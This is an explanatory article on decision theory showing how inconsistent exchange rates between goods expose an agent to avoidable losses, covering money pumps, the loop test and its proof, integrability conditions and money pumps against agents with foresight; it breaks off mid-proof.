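# Why inconsistent exchange rates lead to avoidable losses

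## What is the claim about inconsistent exchange rates?

Decision theory studies how an agent (anything that makes choices, such as a person, firm or machine) ought to choose, given what it wants. An agent that wants several things has to give up some of one to get more of another, and many writers in the field have argued that it must do so at consistent rates. If the rates are inconsistent, the agent will in some circumstances lose something it could have kept, or end up with less than it could have got from the same opportunities. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers mostly use this argument as a step towards a larger thesis, that a rational agent maximises *expected utility*, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

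Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, works through a small example with two kinds of fruit in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for the explanatory website Arbital. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and makes three trades.

| Step | Apples held | Oranges held | What an orange must be worth for the trade to make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
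| Start | 8 | 1 | |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | at least 4 apples |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | at most 2 apples |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | at most 3 apples |

Let p be the value of an orange in apples. In the first trade, Alice gives up 8 apples and gets 2 oranges, so she breaks even or gains only if p is at least 4. In the second, she gives up an orange and gets 2 apples, so she breaks even or gains only if p is at most 2. No value of p meets both conditions. The third trade is slightly less bad than the second, but it is also inconsistent with the first.

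Alice has also lost 3 apples and got nothing in return. If she had refused all three trades, she would still have 8 apples and 1 orange, but now she has 5 apples and 1 orange. This is a loss however much she values oranges, as long as she prefers more apples to fewer.

### Goods, prices and dominance

A *good* is anything the agent wants more of and can trade, such as fruit, money, or lives saved if the agent is spending a health budget. A *bundle* is a list of how much of each good the agent holds, so Alice goes from (8, 1) to (5, 1). An *exchange rate* is how much of one good an agent will give or take for one unit of another. Alice gives 4 apples per orange when she buys and accepts 2, then 3, when she sells.

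A *price list* gives each good a number so that all the agent's trades fit the ratios of these numbers. Suppose a trade changes the agent's holdings by t₁, t₂, …, where gains are positive and losses are negative. An accepted trade fits the prices p₁, p₂, … if p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + … is zero or more, and a refused trade fits if the sum is zero or less. The prices must be positive because the agent wants more of every good, and because a list of zeros would fit any behaviour. In the Arbital essay, Yudkowsky gives an example with four fruits, in which an orange is worth 2 apples, a plum 0.5 and a strawberry 0.1. An agent with this price list will trade 4 strawberries for a plum, because it gives up 0.4 apples' worth of fruit and gets 0.5. It won't trade 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple, because it would give up 4 and get 3.

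A strategy, in this setting, is a complete set of answers to the offers that come the agent's way. A strategy is *dominated* when another available one gives at least as much of every good and more of some. It is *strictly dominated* when another available one gives more of every good. Refusing everything dominates what Alice did. Yudkowsky calls her strategy "strictly dominated across all categories of fruit", which on these definitions is too strong: she has one orange either way, and no other selection from her three offers, each taken whole or left, would have given her more of both fruits. (If she could take trades in part, she could have had more of both.)

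The claim is that either some price list fits all the trades that the agent accepted and refused, or some rearrangement of those trades would have given it at least as much of every good and more of at least one. Yudkowsky writes that there must be "some way to rearrange Alice's trades" that yields more fruit. By "more" he means more of some fruits and no less of any other, such as the same number of plums and apples with one more orange and two more strawberries. The claim needs conditions on the offers, chiefly that they are small or divisible.

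The claim fits the definition in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, under which an observer must be able to view the agent's beliefs or behaviour as consistent in a certain way, or else the agent suffers a certain penalty. Here the consistency is the existence of a price list and the penalty is a dominated strategy. The claim is interesting because it assumes so little. Its only premise is that Alice wants more of each fruit, so nobody has to measure how much she likes oranges or ask whether she likes them better than apples. Yet the conclusion is that, unless she is wasteful, there are numbers that fit everything she does.

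### Going round in a circle, and simply ending with less

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns the agent to its starting point at a loss. In Yudkowsky's example, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. He now has the slice he started with and is a penny poorer. Only one of his three preferences has to be strong enough for him to pay to satisfy it. Yudkowsky adds that the penny can stand for the time spent moving slices about, which nobody gets back, whereas an actual penny would only change hands.

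Circular preferences among whole options require at least three options, since preferring A to B and B to A at once is a contradiction. Exchange rates can be inconsistent with only two goods, as Alice's are, because the quantities traded can vary. She can like both fruits and still give up more of one to get the other than she accepts when she trades back.

For a money pump to work as an argument, Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, requires that an otherwise rational agent would, in some possible situation, end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it faced. The agent must have this knowledge because losing to someone who knows more is no sign of irrationality. But an agent that knows the whole series of offers can also use *foresight*, choosing now in light of what it expects to choose later, and may turn down an early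 trade that it would have accepted if it were the only offer. Whether a given pump succeeds therefore depends on the order of the offers, what the agent knows about them and how it reasons about its own later choices.

The dominance form of the argument compares what the agent chose with what it could have chosen from the same offers, so it doesn't need the series of trades. Suppose Alice, who has 8 apples and 1 orange, refuses an orange for 3 apples at one stall and then buys one for 4 apples at the next. She ends with 4 apples and 2 oranges. If she had given the opposite answers, she would have 5 apples and 2 oranges. No price list fits both decisions, because refusing implies that an orange is worth at most 3 apples to her and buying implies that it is worth at least 4. But nobody has traded her back to her original number of oranges with fewer apples, and these two decisions don't show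 that anyone could, because they give no evidence that she would sell an orange for fewer than 4 apples.

The drawback of this wider reach is that it includes choices made by people whose preferences are consistent. A shopper who refused the first orange in the hope of a better price at the second stall, and found a worse one, would leave exactly the same record. A dominated set of choices is certainly worse than another set the offers allowed, but whether it counts against the chooser depends on what she knew when she chose.

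An agent's rates pass the *loop test* if no closed round of trades at those rates leaves the agent with less. They pass the *dominance test* if no rearrangement of accepted and refused trades would have left the agent with more. Alice's original three trades fail both tests, since they leave her with the same one orange and 3 fewer apples. Her two visits to the stalls fail only the dominance test.

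### What the claim leaves open

The claim doesn't determine how many apples an orange is worth. An agent that values an orange at half an apple and one that values it at fifty apples can both trade without waste. Similarly, three pizza toppings have six possible strict rankings, with more rankings possible if ties are allowed, and an agent with any of the six avoids the money pump. The claim also doesn't determine which of Alice's trades was the mistake. If she drops the first, any rate up to 2 apples per orange fits the other two, and if she drops the other two, any rate of at least 4 apples per orange fits the first.

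The claim also doesn't settle moral questions. Yudkowsky notes in the Arbital essay that it is separate from whether a person's own happiness should count for more than a stranger's. It is also separate from utilitarianism, which he describes as the view that all lives, or all sentient lives, deserve equal weight.

The claim is also about behaviour, not psychology. Alice might never think in apples per orange. She might trade by habit, or keep adjusting her choices until she sees no improvement. If her trades involve no avoidable loss, an observer can still find prices that fit them. Often a range of prices fits, and nothing shows that any one of them is the price in her head. For example, a hospital administrator who would be appalled to put a money value on a life can spend his budget exactly as if he had done so.

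Once apples, oranges and plums have consistent relative prices, those prices can be stated in a neutral unit, which Yudkowsky calls a utilon. An apple is worth 1 utilon, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. The rule that assigns these numbers is a *utility function*. Multiplying them all by 9.2 would not change any of the agent's choices, and any good could serve as the unit instead. Yudkowsky suggests the joy of watching a cat chase a laser pointer for ten seconds. Utility is therefore a way of writing down the rates at which the agent trades the things it wants, although the word can misleadingly suggest a further thing that the agent ought to want.

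### Where the argument comes from

The idea that inconsistent attitudes expose a person to sure losses goes back at least to the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, he remarked that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. This means the bettor could find a set of bets such that the person would accept each one but would lose money on them overall, whatever happened. Ramsey's remark concerned belief and betting odds, and the extension to preferences among goods came later.

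Philosophers still retell an example from *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955). A cynical department head offers a Mr. S. a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the higher rank matters more to him than $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 matters more than rank. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes first object that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally, because whichever job he takes, he prefers another. They then show the department head profiting from these preferences. Mr. S. pays $25 to move from assistant to associate and another $25 to move from associate to full. As he walks away, the department head calls him back to mention that the assistant post could be arranged too. A third payment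 of $25 would leave Mr. S. where he began, but $75 poorer. A footnote credits the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation.

Davidson and colleagues also recognized that Mr. S. might not be inconsistent, since he makes his choices one after another and each might reflect an orderly ranking he held at the time. They therefore treated preferences as dispositions that last over a period, with choices as evidence for them, and allowed that they would withdraw their verdict if Mr. S. had changed his mind along the way. Likewise, if Alice came to like oranges less after the first trade, her later trades show a change of taste rather than inconsistent exchange rates.

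Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, brought the argument to artificial intelligence. The classical theorems of John von Neumann and others begin from axioms that a rational agent is supposed to accept, and Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, pointed out that a machine with a complicated history has no particular reason to obey anyone's axioms. He thought it much stronger to say that disobeying them has a cost. His example is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so drives round and round, using up time and energy. (Yudkowsky passes this on as a line about taxi rides; in the 2007 talk the agent does its own driving.)

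The following year, in a talk that used Memphis, New York and Chicago as the cities, Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) defined being exploited as losing resources with no compensating benefit according to the system's own values. By this definition, a traveller who enjoys the drive is not being exploited. Omohundro also predicted that self-improving machines would find and remove such weaknesses in themselves where doing so did not take too many resources, and would end up close to the rational agent of economics. That prediction needs much more support than the observation that going in circles is wasteful.

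Yudkowsky's essay discusses the circular preferences alongside the fruit trades and draws a general lesson about prices. In the main text he writes of a "coherence theorem" and of what "we've only proven" about an agent's outward behaviour. He withdraws most of this in a footnote, where he calls his demonstrations "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" and says they contain nothing that a mathematician would accept as a proof. For trades that don't involve chance, the Arbital essay works through Alice's case and states the rule for any number of fruits, but does not derive it.

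## When do exchange rates fit a single price list?

The Arbital essay can price every fruit in utilons only because the exchange rates between pairs of fruits are consistent. With two fruits at fixed rates, consistency only requires that the agent never gives up more of the other fruit for an orange than it would accept in return for one. With three or more fruits, each rate can look reasonable by itself while the rates are inconsistent as a set.

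### Three fruits at fixed rates

Suppose an agent will always swap 1 orange for 2 apples, 1 apple for 2 plums, and 1 orange for 5 plums, in either direction and in any quantity. It has 5 plums when it meets a trader who knows these rates.

| Step | Apples | Oranges | Plums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Gives 5 plums for 1 orange | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 0 | 0 |
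| Gives 2 apples for 4 plums | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The agent made every trade at its own rate and is one plum short. If the fruit is divisible, the trader can repeat the round, and each round leaves the agent with four-fifths of the plums it had at the start of that round. After ten rounds it has about half a plum. In the other direction (4 plums for 2 apples, 2 apples for an orange, an orange for 5 plums) the agent would gain a plum, but since it accepts trades both ways, the trader can choose the direction. An agent that foresaw the whole round might refuse to start, but its rates would still be inconsistent.

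No price list fits these rates. If a plum is worth 1, then an apple is worth 2. An orange is then worth 4 at its exchange rate with apples, but 5 at its exchange rate with plums. All three rates can hold only if every price is zero. A price list would fit if any one rate changed, so that an orange was worth 4 plums, an apple was worth 2.5 plums, or an orange was worth 2.5 apples.

With three or more goods, exchange rates can fail to fit a single price list because there are more rates than prices to choose. A set of n goods has n(n−1)/2 pairs, each with its own rate. A price list has n prices, but only their ratios matter, so we can set one price to 1 and choose the other n−1. Two goods have one rate and one free price, so any rate fits. Three goods have three rates and two free prices, so two of the rates determine the third. Ten goods have 45 rates and 9 free prices, so an agent that picks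 all 45 rates separately is setting 36 more than it can choose freely, and any of those 36 could contradict the others.

### The loop test and its proof

Few people buy and sell at the same rate, so the test should allow for a difference. Let r(i,j) be the least amount of good j that the agent will accept for one unit of good i. If r(orange, plum) is 5, the agent will give up an orange for 5 or more plums. The same notation covers buying an orange with plums. If r(plum, orange) is 1/3, the agent wants at least a third of an orange for each plum, so it will give at most 3 plums for an orange.

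A loop is a chain of trades that ends with the good it began with, such as plums to oranges to apples to plums. An agent that starts with one unit and gets its minimum at every step ends with a number of units equal to the product of the rates. In the example above, the product is 1/5 × 2 × 2 = 4/5, so four-fifths of the plums remain. Alice gave 4 apples for an orange and later took 2 apples for one, so her rates don't fit a single price list even with only two goods, since their product is 1/4 × 2 = 1/2.

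An accepted trade fits a price list p if the agent gets at least as much value as it gives up. When the agent trades one unit of good i, worth p(i), for r(i,j) units of good j, worth p(j) each, this means r(i,j) ≥ p(i)/p(j). The loop test is the theorem that positive prices satisfying this inequality for every pair of goods exist if and only if the product of the rates around every loop is at least 1.

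One half of the proof is short. If such prices exist, the product of the exchange rates around a loop through goods 1, 2 and 3 is at least p(1)/p(2) × p(2)/p(3) × p(3)/p(1), which equals 1 because the prices cancel. The same argument works for a loop of any length.

For the other half, suppose that every loop multiplies to at least 1, and build the prices. Take logarithms, and call log r(i,j) the length of the step from i to j. Multiplying rates along a chain of trades now amounts to adding lengths, and our assumption becomes that no loop has a negative total length. Pick one good as the base, say plums, and let h(i) be the length of the shortest chain of trades from good i to plums. A shortest chain always exists. If a chain visits some good twice it contains a loop, and cutting out the loop never makes the chain longer, so only the chains without repeats matter, and there are finitely many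 of those. (With a negative loop there would be no shortest chain, because every extra lap would shorten it.)

Set p(i) equal to e raised to the power h(i). Then p(i) is the smallest number of plums that a trader could leave the agent with in exchange for one unit of i, given that the agent never takes less than its minimum. To see that these prices fit, take any two goods i and j. One way to get from i to plums is to step to j and then follow the shortest chain from there. This route is at least as long as the shortest chain from i, so h(i) ≤ log r(i,j) + h(j). Exponentiating both sides gives p(i) ≤ r(i,j) × p(j), which is the inequality we wanted.

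If the agent refuses to trade a pair of goods on any terms, its rate for that pair counts as infinite and imposes no condition. The construction only needs some chain of trades from each good to plums.

The theorem also rules out losses from trades that don't form a loop. If fitting prices exist, no accepted trade lowers the total value of the agent's holdings at those prices, so no series of accepted trades can leave it with less of something and no more of anything else.

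### Buying at one rate and selling at another

Here is an agent with a gap between its buying and selling rates for every pair.

| Good traded | Pays at most | Sells for at least | Condition on prices, with a plum at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, in plums | 3 | 5 | orange between 3 and 5 |
| Apple, in plums | 1 | 2 | apple between 1 and 2 |
| Orange, in apples | 2 | 3 | orange between 2 and 3 times the apple |

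Every loop passes. For instance, going from plums to oranges to apples to plums gives 1/3 × 3 × 2 = 2. The prices can be built as in the proof. An orange brings 5 plums sold directly and 3 × 2 = 6 through apples, so the shortest chain gives 5. An apple brings 2 plums directly and 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 through oranges, so its price is 2. The list (orange 5, apple 2, plum 1) meets all three conditions.

Other lists do too, such as (3, 1, 1) and (4, 1.5, 1). The shortest chains give the highest price each good can have, but the prices can't be chosen independently within their ranges. For example, an orange can be priced at 3 or an apple at 2, but not both in the same list. The agent will give 2 apples for an orange, so at these prices it would give up goods worth 4 for one worth 3.

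The highest fitting price can also be lower than the direct selling rate. Suppose the agent now sells an orange for 2 apples and keeps its other rates. It still asks for 5 plums in a direct sale, but a trader can get the orange for 2 apples and then buy those apples back for 4 plums. So no fitting price for an orange is higher than 4 plums. In the first example, the same rates harmed the agent because it would *buy* oranges for 5 plums. If it only sells them at that rate, it can't lose in this way.

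*Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) treats bets and securities in a similar way, but drops the usual assumption that a person has a single price at which she would as soon buy as sell a lottery ticket. She may have a buying price and a higher selling price, and the theorem then gives each event a probability between the two prices. So an agent can pass the loop test without having an exact price for anything. The test covers only trades the agent accepts, so it doesn't measure any loss from refusing trades at prices between the two.

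Gaps do make the test longer. When every pair has a single two-way rate, it's enough to check the triangles that include plums, since each of them compares a direct rate with the ratio of two plum prices. With gaps, every triangle can pass while a longer loop fails. Suppose an agent will swap an apple for an orange, an orange for a plum and a plum for a strawberry, each one for one, and will then accept 0.9 of an apple for the strawberry. For every other trade, it demands 10 units for one. Any loop of two or three fruits includes at least one of these 10-for-one trades, so its rates multiply to well over 1. But the agent loses a tenth of an apple when it makes the first four trades in order.

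### The same theorem in currency markets

Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician and economist, worked out the case of two-way rates for money in *Researches into the mathematical principles of the theory of wealth* (Cournot, 1838). He defined the rate between two cities as the amount of silver someone must hand over in one to have a unit of silver paid out in the other. If it's cheaper to send money through a third city than directly, people will do so, and bankers' business will push the rates back until the direct rate equals the product of the other two. Cournot also made the count given above: r cities have r(r−1)/2 rates, counting each rate and its reciprocal as one, and only r−1 of them are independent.

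He also used logarithms, defining the distance between two cities as the logarithm of the rate between them. If the rates are consistent, the distances add up and all the cities lie on one straight line. A city's position on this line is the logarithm of its price, as h(i) is in the proof.

In Cournot's market, the cost of carrying silver is the counterpart to the gap between buying and selling. The rate between two cities can drift only until it's cheaper to ship the metal than to buy a draft. Cournot concluded that among any three cities, at least two will send no silver to each other directly. When two cities do ship directly, the cost of carriage fixes the rate between them. The three costs have unrelated causes, so he thought it "infinitely improbable" that three rates fixed this way would satisfy the loop equation exactly. He added that practice would be less tidy. An agent that sets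 each rate without considering the others would need the same coincidence for its rates to fit a single price list.

The economist David Ellerman published a general proof for two-way rates in 1984. In a later chapter, *Finding the Markets in the Math* (2024), he calls the result the Cournot–Kirchhoff theorem because it matches Gustav Kirchhoff's voltage law of 1847, with multiplication in place of addition. Under Kirchhoff's law, voltages round a circuit sum to zero exactly when each is the difference between two potentials. Under Ellerman's theorem, three conditions are equivalent: a price list exists, the rates round every circle multiply to 1, and the rate from one good to another doesn't depend on the route. His worked example has six goods in a ring, with prices 1, 2, 6, 4, 3 and 12. The rates from each good to the next are 1/2, 1/3, 3/2, 4/3, 1/4 and 12, which multiply to 1. Ellerman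 points out that three gears that all mesh with one another can't turn because they break the same rule.

The same mathematics applies to a market and to a single agent, but the market mechanism that restores consistency doesn't carry over to the agent. In a currency market, people who profit from a loop move the rates as they trade, until the loop is no longer profitable. *Exchange Rates and the Matrix-Tree Theorem* (1994) adds that cash flows between countries, through the balance of payments, then determine which consistent rates prevail. An agent with fixed rates keeps losing plums until it runs out or revises a rate, and the loop test doesn't determine which rate to revise.

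### Rates that change with what the agent holds

So far the agent has traded at the same rates whatever it held, but hardly anyone does this. Someone with nine apples and one orange will usually give more apples for another orange than someone with four of each. For their theorem, Nau and McCardle assume that an agent who accepts each of two bets also accepts both together, and they defend this only for bets too small to affect what the agent thinks of the others. Larger trades can change the agent's exchange rates.

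Suppose an agent values a bundle at √apples + √oranges. A small addition to a holding of x units of either fruit adds value at the rate 1/(2√x), so an orange is worth √(apples/oranges) apples at the margin. That rate is 3 apples per orange when the agent has 9 apples and 1 orange, and 1 when it has 4 of each. These rates apply only to small trades. The agent with 9 apples would give up at most about 2.3 of them for a whole second orange, because the rate falls as it trades.

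The bundles (9, 1) and (4, 4) both have a value of 4, so this agent will give at most 5 apples for 3 oranges to move from the first to the second, and will ask for at least 5 apples for the 3 oranges to move back. It therefore never loses apples on the round trip, although an observer who wrote down the two rates might conclude that it buys oranges for 3 apples each and sells them for 1, which would be worse than what Alice does.

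No other round of trades can hurt the agent either. It accepts a trade only if the value of its bundle doesn't fall, so its final bundle is worth at least as much as its first. A bundle with fewer apples and no more oranges than the first would be worth less, so the agent can't end up with it. The argument works for any number of goods and any way of valuing bundles that treats more of a good as better.

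Suppose an agent always values an apple at as many plums as it has oranges, and always values an orange at one plum. It starts with 1 apple, 2 oranges and 4 plums.

| Step | Apples | Oranges | Plums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Buys an apple for 2 plums (it has 2 oranges) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Swaps an orange for a plum | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Sells an apple for 1 plum (it has 1 orange) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
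| Swaps a plum for an orange | 1 | 2 | 3 |

It has lost a plum. We don't need to restrict the example to small trades, because none of the rates changes during a trade. Buying or selling apples doesn't change the number of oranges, and the rate between oranges and plums is constant.

At every moment, this agent's exchange rates fit a single price list. When the agent has 2 oranges, the prices are 2 for an apple and 1 each for an orange and a plum. When it has 1 orange, all three prices are 1. Each list would pass the loop test on its own. The problem is how the prices change as the agent's holdings change.

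To find the condition the agent breaks, we can price everything in plums. Let A be the number of plums an apple is worth to the agent and O the number an orange is worth, and suppose for now that neither depends on how many plums it has. Suppose also that each extra orange raises A by A′ and each extra apple raises O by O′. The agent makes the same four trades with small amounts, x apples and y oranges. It buys the apples while it has the extra oranges and sells them after giving those oranges up, so it loses about x × y × A′ plums on the apples. It buys the oranges without the extra apples and sells them while it has those apples, so it gains about x × y × O′ plums on the oranges. Its net gain is about x × y × (O′ − A′) plums. If O′ is smaller than A′, the agent loses plums, and if O′ is larger, it loses plums by going round in the opposite direction. It avoids a loss in both directions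 only if O′ and A′ are equal.

So if oranges make apples worth more in plums, apples must make oranges worth more in plums by the same amount. The agent in the table has A′ = 1 and O′ = 0, which means it values apples more when it has more oranges but doesn't value oranges more when it has more apples. With x = y = 1, it loses one plum. We can repair its rates by making an orange worth 1 plum plus 1 more for each apple it holds. It then sells the orange for 3 plums in the second step, buys it back for 2 in the fourth, and finishes with the 4 plums it started with. The repaired rates correspond to the value plums + oranges + apples × oranges, which stays at 8 throughout.

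If A and O also depend on how many plums the agent has, the condition must account for the plums it gives up. The change in the apple price when the agent trades plums for an orange must equal the change in the orange price when it trades plums for an apple. Economists write these effects in a table called the Antonelli matrix, after Giovanni Antonelli, who considered the condition in 1886. The condition holds when the matrix is symmetric.

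### Why two goods never raise the problem

The condition compares how oranges affect the price of apples with how apples affect the price of oranges, where both prices are measured in a third good. With only apples and oranges, there is just one exchange rate, so there is nothing to compare it with. The agent's rate at each bundle gives a direction on a graph of apples against oranges. Following these directions traces a curve of bundles that the agent would swap for one another. If the rate doesn't change too abruptly, the curves never cross, so we can number them from lower to higher, and these numbers are a utility function.

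Even a strange-looking exchange rate can be consistent. Suppose an agent values an orange at as many apples as it holds. We can't drain its apples by selling it oranges when it has many apples and buying them back when it has few, because its rates are those of someone who values a bundle at oranges + log apples. Starting with 8 apples, it will give at most about 5.06 for an orange, which leaves it with 2.94, and it will then want at least 5.06 to part with the orange. Alice lost apples with just two fruits because she had no single rate at each bundle, and she bought at a higher rate than she sold at over the same range of holdings.

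With three goods, the fair small trades at each bundle lie in a tiny plane rather than along a line, and these planes need not join up into surfaces. When they don't, an agent can make a series of fair trades that returns it to its original amounts of two goods but leaves it with more or less of the third. Recovering a utility function from local exchange rates requires integration, so economists call the question of when this is possible the *integrability problem*.

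*The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (Hosoya, 2024) traces the history of this question and gives a recent version of the answer. In 1946 the French mathematician Jean Ville stated the condition in terms of behaviour, ruling out any closed path of trades along which the agent prefers every small step at the rates it has at that point. His paper appeared in English as *The Existence-Conditions of a Total Utility Function* (Ville and Newman, 1951). The agent that lost a plum violates Ville's axiom. If it receives an extra quarter of a plum at each of the four steps, it strictly prefers every trade and ends with the bundle it began with. If it receives only an extra tenth each time, it still prefers every trade but ends 0.6 of a plum down.

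In 1950, Paul Samuelson described a similar victim, a consumer he called "easily cheated". This consumer is indifferent between bundles x and y, between y and z, and between z and a shrunken copy of x that has less of everything. Three swaps that the consumer doesn't mind therefore take it from x to the shrunken copy.

Hurwicz and Richter (1979), in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory*, proved that Ville's ban on cycles is equivalent to the symmetry condition. They found the ban more attractive because its meaning for behaviour is clear, whereas symmetry is a condition on partial derivatives. Hosoya extends the result to rates that may have kinks but no jumps, showing that the ban holds if and only if a single utility function has the agent's rates as its local rates. According to Gardes and Garrouste (2004), in *Houthakker and Ville's contributions to demand theory*, Ville had a one-page general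 proof of integrability before the Dutch economist Hendrik Houthakker gave his, but the literature largely ignored it.

Hosoya shows that every agent of this kind satisfies the condition when there are two goods, but that with three or more, the rates that satisfy it are "nowhere dense" among all possible rates. This means any range of possible rates, however narrow, contains a narrower one in which every agent fails the condition. He concludes that modelling a person as maximising utility is a strong assumption, although he doesn't think that this alone is a reason to give it up. An agent meets the condition automatically if its rates all come from one way of valuing bundles, but would almost certainly fail it if it learned the rates for each good separately.

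An agent that is close to symmetry may not lose much, though. The loss in a small round is the product of the two amounts traded and the difference between O′ and A′, so the agent loses very little per round if the two effects are nearly equal. A small gap between its buying and selling rates can eliminate even that loss. If the agent in the table asked for a quarter of a plum in its favour on every trade, nobody could profit from those four trades. The agent loses a lot when it is far from symmetry and willing to trade large amounts on thin margins.

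Inconsistent rates can cause problems even without a cheat. Hosoya also considers a consumer that knows only its rates at the bundle it currently holds, and keeps making small trades that look like improvements at fixed market prices and within a fixed budget. If its rates violate Ville's axiom, then for some prices these trades can take it in a circle forever, so it never settles on a bundle.

### One utility function in place of one price list

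An agent whose exchange rates contain no loops can still prefer extremes to mixtures. In Hosoya's example, an agent gives each of two goods a marginal value equal to the amount it already has, so the more apples it has, the more it wants another. Its rates come from the utility function ½(apples² + oranges²), so no loop of trades can leave it worse off. Suppose it can afford two fruits in total, and the market swaps apples and oranges one for one. At one of each, its own rate matches the market's, so it sees no reason to make a small trade. But this is the worst way to spend its budget, with a utility of 1, compared with 2 for spending everything on one fruit. Hurwicz and Richter likewise found that Ville's condition doesn't imply the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which forbids a consumer to choose x when y is affordable and then choose y when x is affordable.

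The weak axiom does not imply Ville's axiom either. Hosoya cites a three-good example that David Gale published in 1960, in which a consumer satisfies the weak axiom but violates Ville's. Detecting the violation takes a longer round of trades, since comparing the consumer's choices two at a time would never reveal it.

Consistency requires a single price list when exchange rates are constant, and a single utility function when they depend on holdings. In the second case, the price of each good at a given bundle is the utility that a little more of it would add. A fixed price list is the special case in which the utility function is the total value of the goods at those prices. Someone who gives 3 apples for an orange on Monday and 1 on Friday may be consistent if she held different amounts of fruit on the two days. Showing that she is inconsistent requires knowing what she held each time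 and finding a round of trades that leaves her with less than she started with.

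## Can an agent that sees the trades coming avoid the loss?

Once we fix the amounts, a loop of exchange rates becomes a cycle of preferences. The agent that lost a plum values an orange as much as 5 plums. It prefers 5 plums to 4, values 4 plums as much as 2 apples, and values 2 apples as much as the orange. Only one of these preferences is strict, but we can make every step strict by choosing larger amounts. At the same rates, the agent prefers 5 oranges to 24 plums, because the oranges are worth 25 plums to it. It prefers 24 plums to 11 apples, because the plums are worth 12 apples. And it prefers 11 apples to 5 oranges, because the apples are worth 5.5 oranges.

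Call the 5 oranges A, the 24 plums B and the 11 apples C. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Money-Pump Arguments* examines strict cycles like this one for any kind of option. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes, and who prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. She therefore prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three. But she prefers three lumps to one, because she can taste that difference and likes the sweeter cup.

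To include a small payment, let A⁻ be the outcome in which the agent has the 5 oranges but has paid a penny. If the agent values a penny less than a plum, it still prefers A⁻ to B. We also assume it prefers C to A⁻, just as it prefers C to A.

### How foresight stops the standard pump

In the standard pump the agent starts with A, and an exploiter makes up to three offers. The first refusal ends the offers.

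| Offer | Agent that takes each offer in isolation | Agent with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. C for A | Accepts, as it prefers C to A | Accepts, as it expects to keep C |
| 2. B for C | Accepts, as it prefers B to C | Refuses, as accepting would lead to A⁻ |
| 3. A⁻ for B | Accepts, as it prefers A⁻ to B | Would accept, but never gets this far |
| Ends with | A⁻ | C |

The agent with foresight reasons from the last offer to the first, a method called *backward induction*. At the third offer, it would trade B for A⁻. It knows at the second offer that trading C for B would therefore leave it with A⁻, so it would keep C, which it prefers. At the first offer, it knows that if it trades A for C it will keep C, and it makes the trade because it prefers C to A. It makes no further trades and pays nothing.

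Planning alone doesn't prevent the loss, because the agent also has to predict whether it will keep to its plan. Suppose it considers every possible outcome and decides to aim for B, which seems reasonable. It makes the first two trades as planned. But when it then has to choose between B and A⁻, it drops the plan and pays, ending up with A⁻.

### Two pumps that work on an agent with foresight

Many philosophers thought this settled the matter until *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) described an exploiter who repeats any refused offer in the next round. Suppose there are three rounds. In the last round, the agent will accept any trade on offer, because each one gives it something it prefers to what it has. It will also accept in the second round. So if it refuses in the first round, it will make two trades and end with B, and if it accepts, it will make three and end with A⁻.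 It prefers A⁻ to B, so it accepts and pays. Rabinowicz proves that the result holds for cycles of any length and for any number of rounds.

This pump depends on the agent's trust in its own later choices. Suppose the agent expects that, if it accepted the first trade, it would then blunder and end up with C. Refusing would lead to B, which it prefers to C, so it should refuse, and it then doesn't pay. It expects to blunder only after an irrational first step, and it isn't obvious that an agent that has just acted irrationally must still trust itself to act rationally.

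Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the difficulty by putting the payment first. In their Upfront Money Pump, the agent again starts with A and gets up to three offers, but now the offers stop once the agent accepts one. The table follows the order of the agent's reasoning.

| Offer | What the agent expects if it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|
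| 3. C for A | A | Takes C |
| 2. B for A | C | Takes B |
| 1. A⁻ for A | B | Takes A⁻ |

The first offer is to hand over a penny for nothing. The agent accepts because it would otherwise swap its 5 oranges for 24 plums at the next offer, and it would rather keep the oranges and lose a penny. It could have kept the oranges for free by refusing three times, but it knows that it wouldn't.

An agent that takes each offer in isolation loses nothing to this pump. It sees no point in the first offer, prefers its oranges to the plums in the second, and takes the apples in the third. So the standard pump works only on an agent without foresight, and the Upfront pump only on an agent with it. Rabinowicz's persistent exploiter takes a penny from both, provided the agent with foresight trusts itself.

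The Upfront pump needs less trust because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the offers. We only have to assume that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to stay rational, at points it can reach without having done anything irrational. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose it were rational to refuse both the first offer and the second. The agent would then reach the third offer with a clean record, and it would take C. Knowing this at the second offer, it would be choosing between B and C, and refusing B would be irrational. So at least one of the two refusals is irrational.
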